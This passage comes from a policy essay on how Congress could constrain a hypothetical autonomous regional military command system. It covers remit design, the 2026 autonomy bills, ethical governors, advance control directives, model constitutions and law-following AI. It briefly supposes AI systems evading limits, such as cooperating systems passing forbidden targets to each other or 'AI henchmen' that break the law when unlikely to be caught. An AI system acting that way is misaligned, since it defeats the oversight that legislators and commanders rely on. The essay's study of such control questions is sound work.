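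The legally safest American arrangement is for Congress to set the system's remit by statute, for a joint committee to monitor how the Pentagon uses it, and for a Senate-confirmed executive officer to have the power to override the system. But that officer would still work for the president, who can dismiss the officer at any time. If the president wants the system to keep running and the committee wants it stopped, the officer has every incentive to side with the president. The officer can refuse only by pointing to a statute that already forbids what the president wants, so Congress has to specify the forbidden acts in the statute before the system is switched on.

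## Defining what the system may do

The remit is the natural place to specify in advance what an autonomous command system may and may not do. Several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of one bill in its draft of the NDAA. These texts would require the Pentagon to have limits on autonomous weapons, but would let commanders decide most of what those limits are. It is also doubtful how far they would apply to a system that only gives orders to weapons.

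### The choices in a remit

Lawmakers would probably describe the hypothetical regional system's task as defending its region, which covers almost any act that helps. Software with the goal of reducing the number of missiles that reach the region might attack launchers before they fire, then the depots that supply them, then the bridges that the supply lorries cross. It is much safer to list the permitted acts, such as intercepting missiles in flight and firing at launchers that have already fired.

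A remit can easily leave territory vague, because the weapons may be in one area, the sensors may watch a second and the shells may land in a third. A remit that mentions only "the region" does not settle whether artillery may fire across the border. An end date is also a weak limit if the commander who uses the system can extend it.

If the remit has no list of target classes, the law of armed conflict is the main limit on what the system may attack. That law is fairly permissive about soldiers and military objects, and generally allows, for example, an attack on a barracks full of sleeping conscripts. A legislature may be willing to let human officers decide on such an attack, but not to let software do so.

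A ceiling on force needs a total as well as a limit for each strike. With only a 50-kilogram cap per strike, the system could use 100 tonnes of explosive in a day if all 2,000 of its daily engagement decisions were strikes at the cap.

Escalation needs its own rule because striking even an ordinary target can have severe consequences. Destroying an enemy radar might be the best way to protect the region tonight, but if the enemy also relies on that radar to watch for nuclear attack, its leaders may conclude that one is coming. A list of target classes would not prevent this, since radars are routine targets. The remit should therefore list the situations in which an officer must decide, whatever the military value of the strike.

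Even a purely defensive system carries a risk of domestic use. Sensors that detect drones over a border region also record the people who live there. Unless the remit restricts domestic use, a later government could use the system to track smugglers or demonstrators without having to ask the legislature for new authority, although general laws on surveillance and policing would still apply.

Systems that cooperate can get around limits that work for each one separately. A system that is not authorized to attack a bridge could send the coordinates to an ally's system that is, and two systems could each stay under a force ceiling while exceeding it together.

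Finally, approval should apply to a particular version of the software. Engineers might retrain the part that recognises launchers and so change what the system attacks, even though the wording of the remit stays the same.

### What the 2026 bills require

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both senior Democrats on defence, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. According to Liang, the Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted language that largely matches it. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* is stricter in most respects. The two bills handle the choices in a remit as follows.

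| Choice | Coons-Reed bill | HALO Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | No specific rule | Limits on the system's actions, which it may not widen without human authorisation |
| Territory and duration | Time and area must match what commanders and operators intend, or the system must stop or ask | A designated time and area, which the system may not widen without human authorisation |
| Target classes | Target selection must account for risks to things that are not targets | A designated set of targets; a commander must review additions |
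| Ceiling on force | None | None |
| Escalation | No specific rule | Commander's review before the system materially expands its targets or area |
| Use at home | No monitoring or targeting of people in the US without a warrant, with exceptions | A longer list of bans, including location tracking and some purchases of personal data |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch | A human must stay in the chain that informs and carries out the president's decisions |
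| Cooperation with other systems | None | No rule for other weapons, but bans on AI uses follow data shared with other agencies |
| Changes to software | New tests, but "substantially similar" variants keep their approval | New approval if the algorithms change materially |

Neither bill contains a map, a list of permitted targets or a numerical limit on force. That is reasonable in a law covering every autonomous weapon the Pentagon might buy, since a mine-hunting boat and a missile battery need different limits. But even if Congress enacted either bill, it would still have to pass a remit for a particular command system to control it.

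The bills also differ on who reviews the design. The Coons-Reed bill gives both stages of review to the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the second stage. The Pentagon's own directive also requires approval from the under secretary for policy, and the HALO Act keeps that requirement. The Coons-Reed bill would therefore be weaker on this point than the policy it is meant to put into law. The committee may have noticed this, since Liang reports that the committee's text would codify the existing review process.

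The committee's version adds requirements that the Coons-Reed bill lacks or states only in general terms. Systems must have a fail-safe mechanism that permits manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. Some of these requirements may come from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, since Liang reports that the committee used substantial portions of it.

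The other proposals go further on some points. Several Democratic bills, including Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, have more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee's. In the House, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act includes a five-year rule on checking AI-generated targets against non-AI sources.

The House rule addresses a weakness of human approval. An operator who checks an AI-generated target against another AI product may see the same mistake twice. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a non-AI source. A soldier who can see the launcher is clearly one. A satellite photograph is harder to classify if software selected it from thousands and an analyst looked only at that one. The rule would also be hard to apply to the invented system, which could rarely find an independent source for each of 500 decisions in ten minutes.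 Drafters could reasonably limit it to targets on the ground, where errors are more likely to kill civilians and there is often more time to check.

### The ban on AI nuclear launch

The nuclear clause has the longest history of these provisions. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, sought a statutory ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress adopted a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear orders. A statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition, so the 2026 clauses would still add to existing law.

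The clauses differ in scope. The Coons-Reed bill would forbid using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". The committee's text, as quoted by Liang, covers launch "or detonation", which would presumably also stop software from setting off a weapon that a person had already deployed. It does not ban AI in nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in her own bill on 2 June.

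A narrow ban on software making launch decisions still allows it to influence them considerably. Suppose software fuses radar and satellite data, reports that an attack is almost certainly under way, and recommends one of three responses. The president has perhaps ten minutes, chooses the recommended response and gives the order. This complies with the ban because a human made the decision, even though the software supplied nearly everything it was based on.

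The HALO Act would forbid removing humans from decisions "critical to informing and executing" the president's choices, wording that resembles the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy. It would require having a person between the warning software and the president, but that person might not dare to contradict the software.

Neither bill bars a conventional command system from attacking an enemy's nuclear forces or the radars that protect them. Such an attack seems to me the more likely way for the system to contribute to a nuclear war, because it could happen without anyone giving the system a nuclear role.

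### Whether the wording excludes any design

Both the Coons-Reed bill and the committee's text would put into law the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from the Pentagon's directive. The phrase seems to exclude only designs that no serious officer would request, such as a machine that switched itself on and chose which war to fight. The invented system would probably meet this standard even with a thirty-day authorisation, because setting its limits in advance can count as judgement.

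The Coons-Reed bill tries to clarify the phrase by defining two levels of human judgement. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. But both definitions describe risk, and neither specifies what a human must do. A Level 2 weapon goes through the same review as a Level 1 weapon. The only duty the bill adds for Level 2 is a privacy assessment, which applies to AI capabilities and not to weapons.

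Congress could fix this in a few lines. It could require a person to approve each strike by a Level 2 weapon, or each group of strikes within a stated area and time, while letting Level 1 weapons operate under general supervision.

The committee's other phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", is not much better. The text requires a design that "enables" commanders and operators to exercise this responsibility, which a system can do without ever making them look at a target. A court or a superior can also assign responsibility after a strike. A commander may be fully responsible for a strike he knew nothing about. Knowing he will be blamed may make him careful when he sets up the system, but it gives him no control over the strike.

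The HALO Act's wording sets a stronger standard. A "designated commander" must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", and the system's design must require this rather than merely enable it. However, the bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. For a regional defence system, this could be a general with many other duties, who could not examine 2,000 engagements a day. The bill lets one officer be accountable for a whole "class of engagements", which makes this workable but brings back the possibility that the officer approves the class once and never reviews it again.

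The concrete requirements exclude more than the abstract ones. A swarm of drones that nobody could recall after launch would have trouble meeting the committee's requirements for supervision and a means of intervention or termination. Under the HALO Act, an uncrewed platform that loses contact with its operators may not engage targets that no operator has selected. An engineer can test that by jamming the radio link and seeing what the drone does, but it is hard to think of an equivalent test for a requirement for human judgement.

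HALO's drafters should rewrite at least one sentence, which requires a commander's review before a system takes "actions contravening applicable law". The sentence reads as if unlawful strikes were permissible after a review, though its purpose is surely to stop such actions and another section bans unlawful uses of AI outright.

### What the exemptions and waivers permit

The Coons-Reed bill has ten exemptions from its main requirements, including ones for unguided munitions and mines. The first exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment rather than people. The Pentagon's directive has a similar exemption, but only for defending bases or vehicles with people in them. The bill has no such limit, so the invented system could use the exemption to protect an empty warehouse.

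The tenth exemption covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary of defense must find, after a review, that the weapon is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and must then notify the congressional defense committees. The exemption applies if none of the committees objects within thirty days.

The idea behind the exemption is sensible, because an unsupervised interceptor may well make fewer mistakes than one with a tired operator, and a law that forbade it could lead to deaths. But the procedure looks very much like the legislative veto that the Supreme Court rejected in *Chadha*, since one committee could change what the secretary may lawfully do by objecting. If a court struck out the committees' right to object, it would have to decide whether Congress would have wanted the exemption without it. If so, the secretary could field unsupervised weapons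 after merely notifying Congress. A report-and-wait rule would be weaker but would survive a challenge.

The same bill lets the under secretary for research and engineering "temporarily waive" an updated legal review "for longer than one year" if the weapon is for use in a real conflict or there is a compelling national interest. The bill sets no maximum length for the waiver. Any command system used in a real conflict would meet the first condition, so the waiver would be available when a legal review mattered most.

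The HALO Act has no comparable wartime waiver, and its exemption for urgent defence is narrower. The exemption applies if there is too little time for a human to authorise each engagement and if death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. But the Act lists the qualifying systems as those used exclusively against incoming munitions, "or" unmanned aircraft systems. This probably means defences against drones, though read literally it exempts the drones themselves.

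Schiff's bill also requires the Pentagon to review all systems in use and to stop using "immediately" any that it cannot certify. But the same sentence calls for a plan that includes any justification for continuing to use the system during repairs, and a Pentagon lawyer would rely on that clause to keep the system in use. If Congress wants the Pentagon to stop using these systems, it should delete the justification clause or have someone outside the programme judge the justification.

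### Rules for weapons and systems that give orders

Both bills were written mainly for weapons, and both exempt "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". This exemption may be the most important line in either bill for the invented system, which sends orders to batteries and drones from a headquarters.

Under the Coons-Reed bill, the rules arguably still apply to command software. The review covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as any autonomous weapon, and command software is an AI capability. The bill exempts systems that are not weapons, but it lists this exemption among "categories of autonomous weapon systems", all of which are weapons by definition. A court could treat the exemption as having no effect, or it could exempt all software that is not part of a weapon. The second reading would nullify much of what the bill requires for AI capabilities.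 The first seems better to me, although sponsors should not depend on it.

HALO comes closer to describing a command system, since it covers AI used to generate or recommend "courses of action" for decisions about force. But the AI must belong to a weapon system, so the rules on design and review don't cover the invented software if it counts as headquarters equipment.

The HALO Act also exempts non-weapon systems from its list of prohibited uses, which includes the nuclear and surveillance bans. Most software that could track Americans or advise a president on a nuclear launch is not a weapon system, so on a literal reading the bans do not cover their main targets. A court would probably try to avoid a reading that defeats the section. The Coons-Reed bill does not have this problem, because its exemptions leave its prohibitions in place.

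A better approach is to define the system by what happens to its output. The rules could apply to any software whose output a person or machine treats as an order to use force, or routinely carries out without an independent check. The second condition, which covers a staff that approves every proposed target without checking, would need a measurable test, such as the share of proposals that staff reject and the time they spend on each one. A low rejection rate may only mean that the proposals are good, but a low rate combined with a few seconds of review per proposal would be strong evidence of careless checking.

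The gap may matter more as the Pentagon adopts more general-purpose AI. Besides setting rules on autonomous weapons, the Senate bill directs the Pentagon to establish a department-wide "ecosystem" for agentic AI, which is software that carries out tasks by itself (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). Office software of this kind could gradually come to sequence military operations without anyone proposing to build a weapon.

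### Where the NDAA stands in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, no agreed text of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 appeared to be public, so none of the Senate committee's rules on autonomy is law. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, usually near the end of the year, but this one has had unusual trouble.

The Senate committee sent its version to the floor by 18 votes to 9. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* records that a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. Democrats blocked the bill because of the war with Iran and the overall level of spending, and autonomy does not seem to have been a significant issue.

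The House passed its own version on 22 July, narrowly and mostly along party lines, though news reports disagree about the count. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that House leaders also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements. President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that bill.

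Members were still negotiating a final version in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). It is hard to predict whether the Senate committee's human-judgement rules will survive. They have Republican support in the committee, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* mentions no equivalent in the House bill. A short news report could easily omit one. It does mention a programme for reporting AI incidents, and the Senate text has a similar repository, so some version of that is perhaps the most likely to survive.

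A provision may not reach the final text even if both chambers agree on it. Both versions contain provisions to let the armed services repair more of their own equipment, but the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubts that major reforms will be included in the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

If the negotiations fail, the bill will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would have to start again, but their own party would control both armed services committees, so they might get stricter definitions and fewer exemptions. The current text is harder for President Trump to reject because a Republican-led committee backs it, and a new bill would not have that backing.

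### The case for flexible limits

The Pentagon has long held that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and situation. This is a good argument against writing one level into law, because a rule strict enough for a system that searches for people to attack without supervision could make a supervised missile defence useless.

Fixed limits also become outdated during a war. Suppose the remit lets the system fire up to 40 kilometres beyond the border. The enemy will work this out and move its launchers to 45 kilometres. If Congress alone can change the limit, people in the region may die while members debate it. An adversary with looser rules would not have that delay.

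The bills' sponsors have accepted much of this. The Coons-Reed bill would make it official policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI where practicable, and the tenth exemption exists because an unmonitored weapon may sometimes be the safer one. The HALO Act lets humans widen a system's targets or territory at any time and only bars the system from doing so by itself. The sponsors can fairly reply that this limits commanders' flexibility very little.

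Supporters of statutory limits can also argue that the Pentagon can relax its own directive whenever it likes, but would have to ask Congress to relax a statute. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) accordingly urged Congress in October to write strong limits into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

Neither bill really explains how Congress can keep control while giving commanders flexibility. Other areas of law usually solve this problem with an outer and an inner limit. For example, Congress could allow fire up to 60 kilometres beyond the border, and the commander could start with a limit of 40 and extend it when the enemy moved. He could tighten this limit whenever he liked, but would need a new law to go past 60. The outer limit has to leave some slack, or Congress will face constant requests to change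 it, but too much slack would make it meaningless. Past campaigns and war games could help Congress choose the figure.

The objection about lives lost in the gap is also weaker than it appears, because a limit on the command system does not stop human officers from attacking a launcher at 65 kilometres with aircraft or ordinary artillery. They would be slower, and sometimes too slow. Congress should acknowledge this drawback when it sets a limit.

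### A remit for the invented system

A remit for the regional defence system could be quite short. In this draft, the region lies inside the state's borders and the enemy fires from across the border. An annex, which could be classified, lists the weapons, sites and software.

1. **Tasks.** The system may direct the interceptors, armed drones and artillery in the annex, and only to stop missiles and drones from striking the region.
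2. **Place and time.** It may use force over the region and up to 60 kilometres beyond the border, from 1 January to 30 June. Only a new statute may extend these limits.
3. **Targets.** It may attack missiles and uncrewed drones flying towards the region, and launchers that have fired at the region in the previous 30 minutes. It may attack nothing else.
4. **Force.** Apart from interceptors, it may use at most 50 kilograms of explosive in a strike and 10 tonnes in a day.
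5. **Escalation.** An officer must approve the first ground strike after any 72 hours without one, and every strike within a kilometre of a site that the annex lists as serving nuclear forces or national leaders.
6. **Use at home.** Inside the state's borders it may attack only uncrewed objects in flight. It may not keep data that identifies residents.
7. **Nuclear weapons.** It may take no part in selecting targets for nuclear weapons, or in advising on, launching or detonating them.
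8. **Other systems.** It may exchange warnings with the systems in the annex, but may not accept targets from another autonomous system or pass targets to one.
9. **Software.** This authority covers only the version in the annex. It lapses if anyone changes how the system recognises, selects or ranks targets, until the officials responsible for the original review approve the change.
10. **Orders and doubt.** These limits apply to any output that a person or machine treats as an order to use force. If the system cannot establish that an act is within them, it must refer the act to an officer.

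The daily ceiling would allow 200 ground strikes of the maximum size. This is a small share of the system's 2,000 decisions because most of those decisions would be interceptions. The commander could set lower figures as parameters.

The draft clearly permits the system to fire an interceptor at a cruise missile that has crossed the border and is heading for a town in the region. It clearly forbids the system to fire artillery at a fuel depot 30 kilometres beyond the border, because the depot is not on the list of targets. This holds even if the depot supplies every launcher in the area and the law of armed conflict allows the attack. Human officers could still attack the depot under their own orders.

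It can be unclear whether the system may fire after it loses track of a target. For example, a launcher built on an ordinary lorry fires at the region and drives into a tunnel. Ten minutes later five similar lorries come out, and the tracking software gives one of them a 60 per cent chance of being the launcher. The launcher is a permitted target, but the other lorries, which may have civilian drivers, are not. The tenth clause requires the system to consult an officer if it "cannot establish" that the attack is within the limits, but does not specify what probability is enough. The system could fire at once if the threshold were 50 per cent, but at 95 per cent it would have to consult an officer, who might have no better information and would know that the launcher could soon fire again. To choose the threshold, the legislature has to decide how much risk to the drivers it will accept to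 protect people in the region.

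## Writing the system's moral rules in advance

The probability at which the system may fire at a lorry belongs in its moral specification, the written rules and priorities, fixed in advance, that it must apply when making decisions about force. Existing law and military orders can supply much of this specification, but they were written for human officers, who use their own judgement in situations the text doesn't cover. A legislature has to decide what the system should do in those situations.

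### Law, orders and value choices

The law of armed conflict is the set of international rules on whom and what armed forces may attack and what care they must take. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, and requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage anticipated. Under the rules on precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets these rules out most fully, but it accepts the core of each.

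Suppose an enemy launcher is parked beside a block of flats. Distinction permits an attack on the launcher. Whether the attack is proportionate depends on how many residents it is likely to kill and how much damage the launcher could do. The duty of precaution may mean waiting until the launcher drives away, if the delay would not put the region in too much danger.

Rules of engagement are a state's own orders to its forces on when and how they may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise what the law forbids. A government might forbid artillery fire within 300 metres of any school because an earlier strike went wrong. Software can apply that order with a map and a list of schools, but it has no comparable way to determine whether the expected harm to civilians is "excessive".

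Laws and orders usually do not settle how much risk soldiers should take to spare civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences, and critics argued that pilots at that height could not always tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and General Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around foreign civilians as they would around their own.

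A planner choosing how to attack the launcher beside the flats would have to weigh soldiers' lives against residents' lives. Suppose that artillery would probably kill four residents and no soldiers, while a patrol would probably lose two soldiers and kill one resident. The patrol is better if all lives count equally, with three expected deaths against four, but the artillery is better if a soldier's life counts double. Uncrewed weapons make the choice easier in some cases, because a legislature can order the system to risk a drone for a closer look.

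The threshold for firing at the lorry involves a similar choice. Let *p* be the probability that the lorry is the launcher, and *L* the number of deaths in the region that destroying the launcher would prevent. Let *w* be the weight that the legislature gives to wrongly killing one driver, compared with failing to prevent one death. Firing is better on this reckoning when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, so the threshold for *p* is *w* / (*w* + *L*).

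If destroying the launcher would prevent two deaths, a threshold of 50 per cent means that the legislature considers killing a driver twice as bad as failing to prevent a death. A threshold of 95 per cent means that it considers killing a driver 38 times as bad. Members may find both figures uncomfortable, and the calculation does not settle whether an attack with that much doubt is lawful. But any threshold they choose implies some such weight, even if they never calculate it.

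### The ethical governor

The best-known design for putting such rules into a weapon is the ethical governor, by Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor is a separate module between the software that plans a strike and the hardware that carries it out. Its inputs are the proposed strike, sensor data, outside intelligence and a set of coded constraints. It then works through the following steps:

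1. It turns the data into logical statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the strike if the strike would violate any of them.
3. It checks whether at least one order requires the strike. If none does, it blocks the strike even though no rule forbids it.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that should destroy the target with the least harm, and compares that harm with the importance of the target.
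5. It passes on the strike, changes the weapon or release point, or suppresses the strike. If it suppresses a strike, it reports the reason to the planning software so that the planner can try something else.

Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone detected enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a coded rule protected cultural property, including the cemetery. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and allowed the strike even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

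The governor allowed that risk because of a small table that the team had filled in with hypothetical values. The table sets five levels of military necessity against four levels of collateral damage. At the lowest level of necessity, the governor permits no collateral damage, and at the highest it permits "high" damage. A legislature could fill in the twenty cells itself, but it would also have to define "high" and decide who rates each target's military necessity, because a commander who gave every target the top rating would in effect switch off the proportionality check.

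The design keeps constraints from the law of war in a long-term memory that nobody can change without permission from two people, and rules of engagement in a short-term memory that operators update for each mission. This separation would suit an oversight body. Congress could require the remit to go in the long-term memory too.

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that somebody or something must classify the situation before any coded rule applies, which is very hard when fighters do not wear uniforms. The governor partly addresses this by treating a target as ineligible if the perception software's certainty about it is below a preset threshold. At 60 per cent, the lorry might be below the threshold, and the system could send a drone to look again. But this works only if the software's stated certainty is accurate. If the sensors labelled a hospital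 as a warehouse, the governor could bomb it while correctly enforcing its rule about hospitals.

It is unclear whether any military has adopted the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback on the project he handed in and did not know whether the Pentagon would use it. Researchers have kept developing the idea, though. *Practical Challenges* describes a version that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes more recent governors that combine learned estimates of risk with coded obligations.

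### Advance control directives

A governor enforces rules that someone else has to write and take responsibility for. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander do this in an "advance control directive", a signed document that authorises the system's future actions. It is modelled on medical directives in which patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

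The commander starts with information about the system, the likely terrain and enemy, the law, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. The commander then works through simulated operations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down fast operations so that people can examine each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people do not lose interest. From these sessions they work out which actions the system may take and what should trigger them.

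The resulting directive describes the system, the conditions in which it works and the missions it may undertake. It covers legal duties, safety procedures and the recovery of damaged equipment, and specifies who is responsible for each function. It also requires records for later review. In the lorry example, these records would show who chose the threshold and which simulations they had seen.

Devitt borrows a test from medicine, where a patient's consent counts for little if doctors withheld relevant facts. Similarly, a commander who signs after receiving only partial information, selected to suit someone's agenda, has not decided freely and cannot bear full moral responsibility. An oversight body could therefore check what the commander saw before signing, as well as whether the commander signed.

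The medical precedent is not very encouraging. Devitt acknowledges much evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, largely because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody discussed. She replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. This is plausible for intercepting missiles over open country, but less so for striking launchers in a town.

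The analogy also has a problem with consent. Unlike a patient, who signs for treatment of their own body, a commander signs for harm to other people. Devitt correctly points out that commanders still risk prosecution and psychological injury, but those risks do not amount to consent from the lorry drivers. A control directive is best understood as a way to decide in advance who will be responsible.

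A legislature should be wary of one item on Devitt's list, the commander's "risk preferences, values and direction". Devitt expects different commanders to choose different parameters. If those parameters cover civilian harm, people living near the border could face more danger simply because a new general has arrived. The legislature could set the weights for civilians and soldiers itself and leave tactics to the directive.

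### Constitutions for language models

Developers of large language models usually write a document that describes how the model should behave and use it in training, rather than coding a list of rules that can be checked. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a prominent example. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the text to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses. Training then makes the model more likely to give highly ranked responses. The rules end up spread through the model's numerical settings, so an engineer cannot find a specific line of code that protects hospitals.

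Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude consisted of instructions, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that the model had difficulty applying them to new situations. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that the rewritten document explains the reasons for its rules, because Anthropic believes that a model needs to understand why its developers want certain behaviour. The new version also keeps a few absolute bans, for example on helping with biological weapons. A moral specification for the use of force could reasonably do the same, with fixed prohibitions for the worst acts and explained priorities for the rest. Developers would need to test whether a model actually follows such a text.

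Anthropic's published constitution for Claude does not establish what rules a military version follows. Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and says in it that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. In a statement on its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic described itself as the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers, and listed operational planning among the uses of Claude. BISI's *Claude's New Constitution*, a briefing from a London security think tank, calls the exclusion of specialised models a "military deployment exception" and warns of a two-tier system. That reading is a fair inference from the wording, but the passage does not define the specialised uses.

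The other large developers may not provide much more certainty. Scientific American reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen safeguards for use in the Pentagon's unclassified systems. If a company changes its safeguards for one customer, a document about its public product is poor evidence of how that customer's version behaves.

Writing the rules in advance has some urgency because the US military has reportedly used Claude for targeting decisions in the war with Iran (Shany 2026). According to a commentary published by the University of Oxford, protections built into a model give stronger guarantees than a contract with the government, since outsiders can hardly monitor compliance in national security work. That holds only if the armed forces receive the version with those protections. A statute could require the Pentagon to give the oversight body the specification that developers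 used for the deployed version, in a classified annex if necessary.

### AI that obeys the law

A legislature could require the machine to obey existing laws instead of writing a new moral text for it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government. These agents would be loyal to the people who instruct them but would refuse illegal orders. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for the people they serve whenever they were likely to get away with it.

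O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, as older proposals assumed. A model could look up the relevant rule and consult a lawyer in hard cases. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the law of agency, which assumes that agents must still obey the law while serving someone else. Soldiers, similarly, must refuse manifestly unlawful orders.

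The case for writing the rules in advance is strong in the armed forces, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from liability afterwards. A machine that refuses an unlawful strike prevents harm that courts might never remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring government bodies to show that an agent follows the law before they deploy it. An oversight body could add that requirement to the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons.

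It is much harder to decide what the system should do when the law is unclear. One option is for it to predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of bribed judges or a presidential pardon. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many rules binding the executive never reach a court, and American judges very rarely review military targeting. The system would therefore have few rulings on which to base its predictions.

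The president can also issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require a machine to refuse an act that the president's lawyers have declared legal. Congress can reduce the problem by writing prohibitions that need little interpretation. For example, a ban on artillery fire within 300 metres of a listed school leaves government lawyers much less room to argue than a ban on "excessive" strikes.

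Requiring the system to obey the law would also leave many value choices unmade. A law-following command system could still bombard the sleeping conscripts in their barracks. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI "plausibly desirable". For a command system it seems clearly desirable as a minimum, with the remit and the moral specification setting stricter limits.

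### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. On their view, a machine that decides to kill would have to match the moral judgement of a good soldier, but programmers can give it only rules or procedures. A car speeding towards a checkpoint may be carrying a bomb or a woman in labour, and an experienced soldier may notice something about the driver that the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate.

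A moral specification can forbid the acts that the legislature most wants to prevent and send doubtful cases to an officer, so it does not have to reproduce moral judgement. A ban on firing near schools will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a school is empty and the launcher beside it is about to fire. In such cases the legislature will have chosen to err on the side of holding fire, but people in the region may die as a result.

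Language models also weaken the assumption that programmers must supply the rules. They learn from enormous numbers of human examples, which include much moral judgement that nobody wrote down as a rule. But the resulting model is harder to inspect than a list of constraints. A legislature that chooses a flexible model over a rigid governor is less able to check what it has approved, so it may also want a governor to check the model's proposed strikes.

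Some philosophers reach the opposite conclusion to Purves and his co-authors. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) points to similarities between the structures of law and morality, and argues that the values behind the rule of law favour automation. A machine can apply a rule without anger or favouritism, but MacIntosh would also defend letting machines formulate the law, which would leave a legislature that accepted this with nothing to control.

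Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. This objection applies however well the rules are drafted, so a legislature that finds it convincing should bar the system from attacking people. The draft remit for the regional defence system only partly does this, because it permits strikes on launchers, which often have crews.

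### Cases that nobody foresaw

Drafters cannot list every situation in which the rules will apply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare instructions for a machine with a contract. A complete contract would specify the right action and reward in every possible situation. Economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one, because they cannot imagine every case, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in a machine's instructions are equally routine and largely unavoidable.

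They illustrate this with a robot that earns rewards for moving boxes across a room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its rewards don't cover vases. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the missing term. For the regional defence system, the equivalent of the vase might be a convoy of refugees that stops beside a launcher, or a hospital that moves into an office building overnight.

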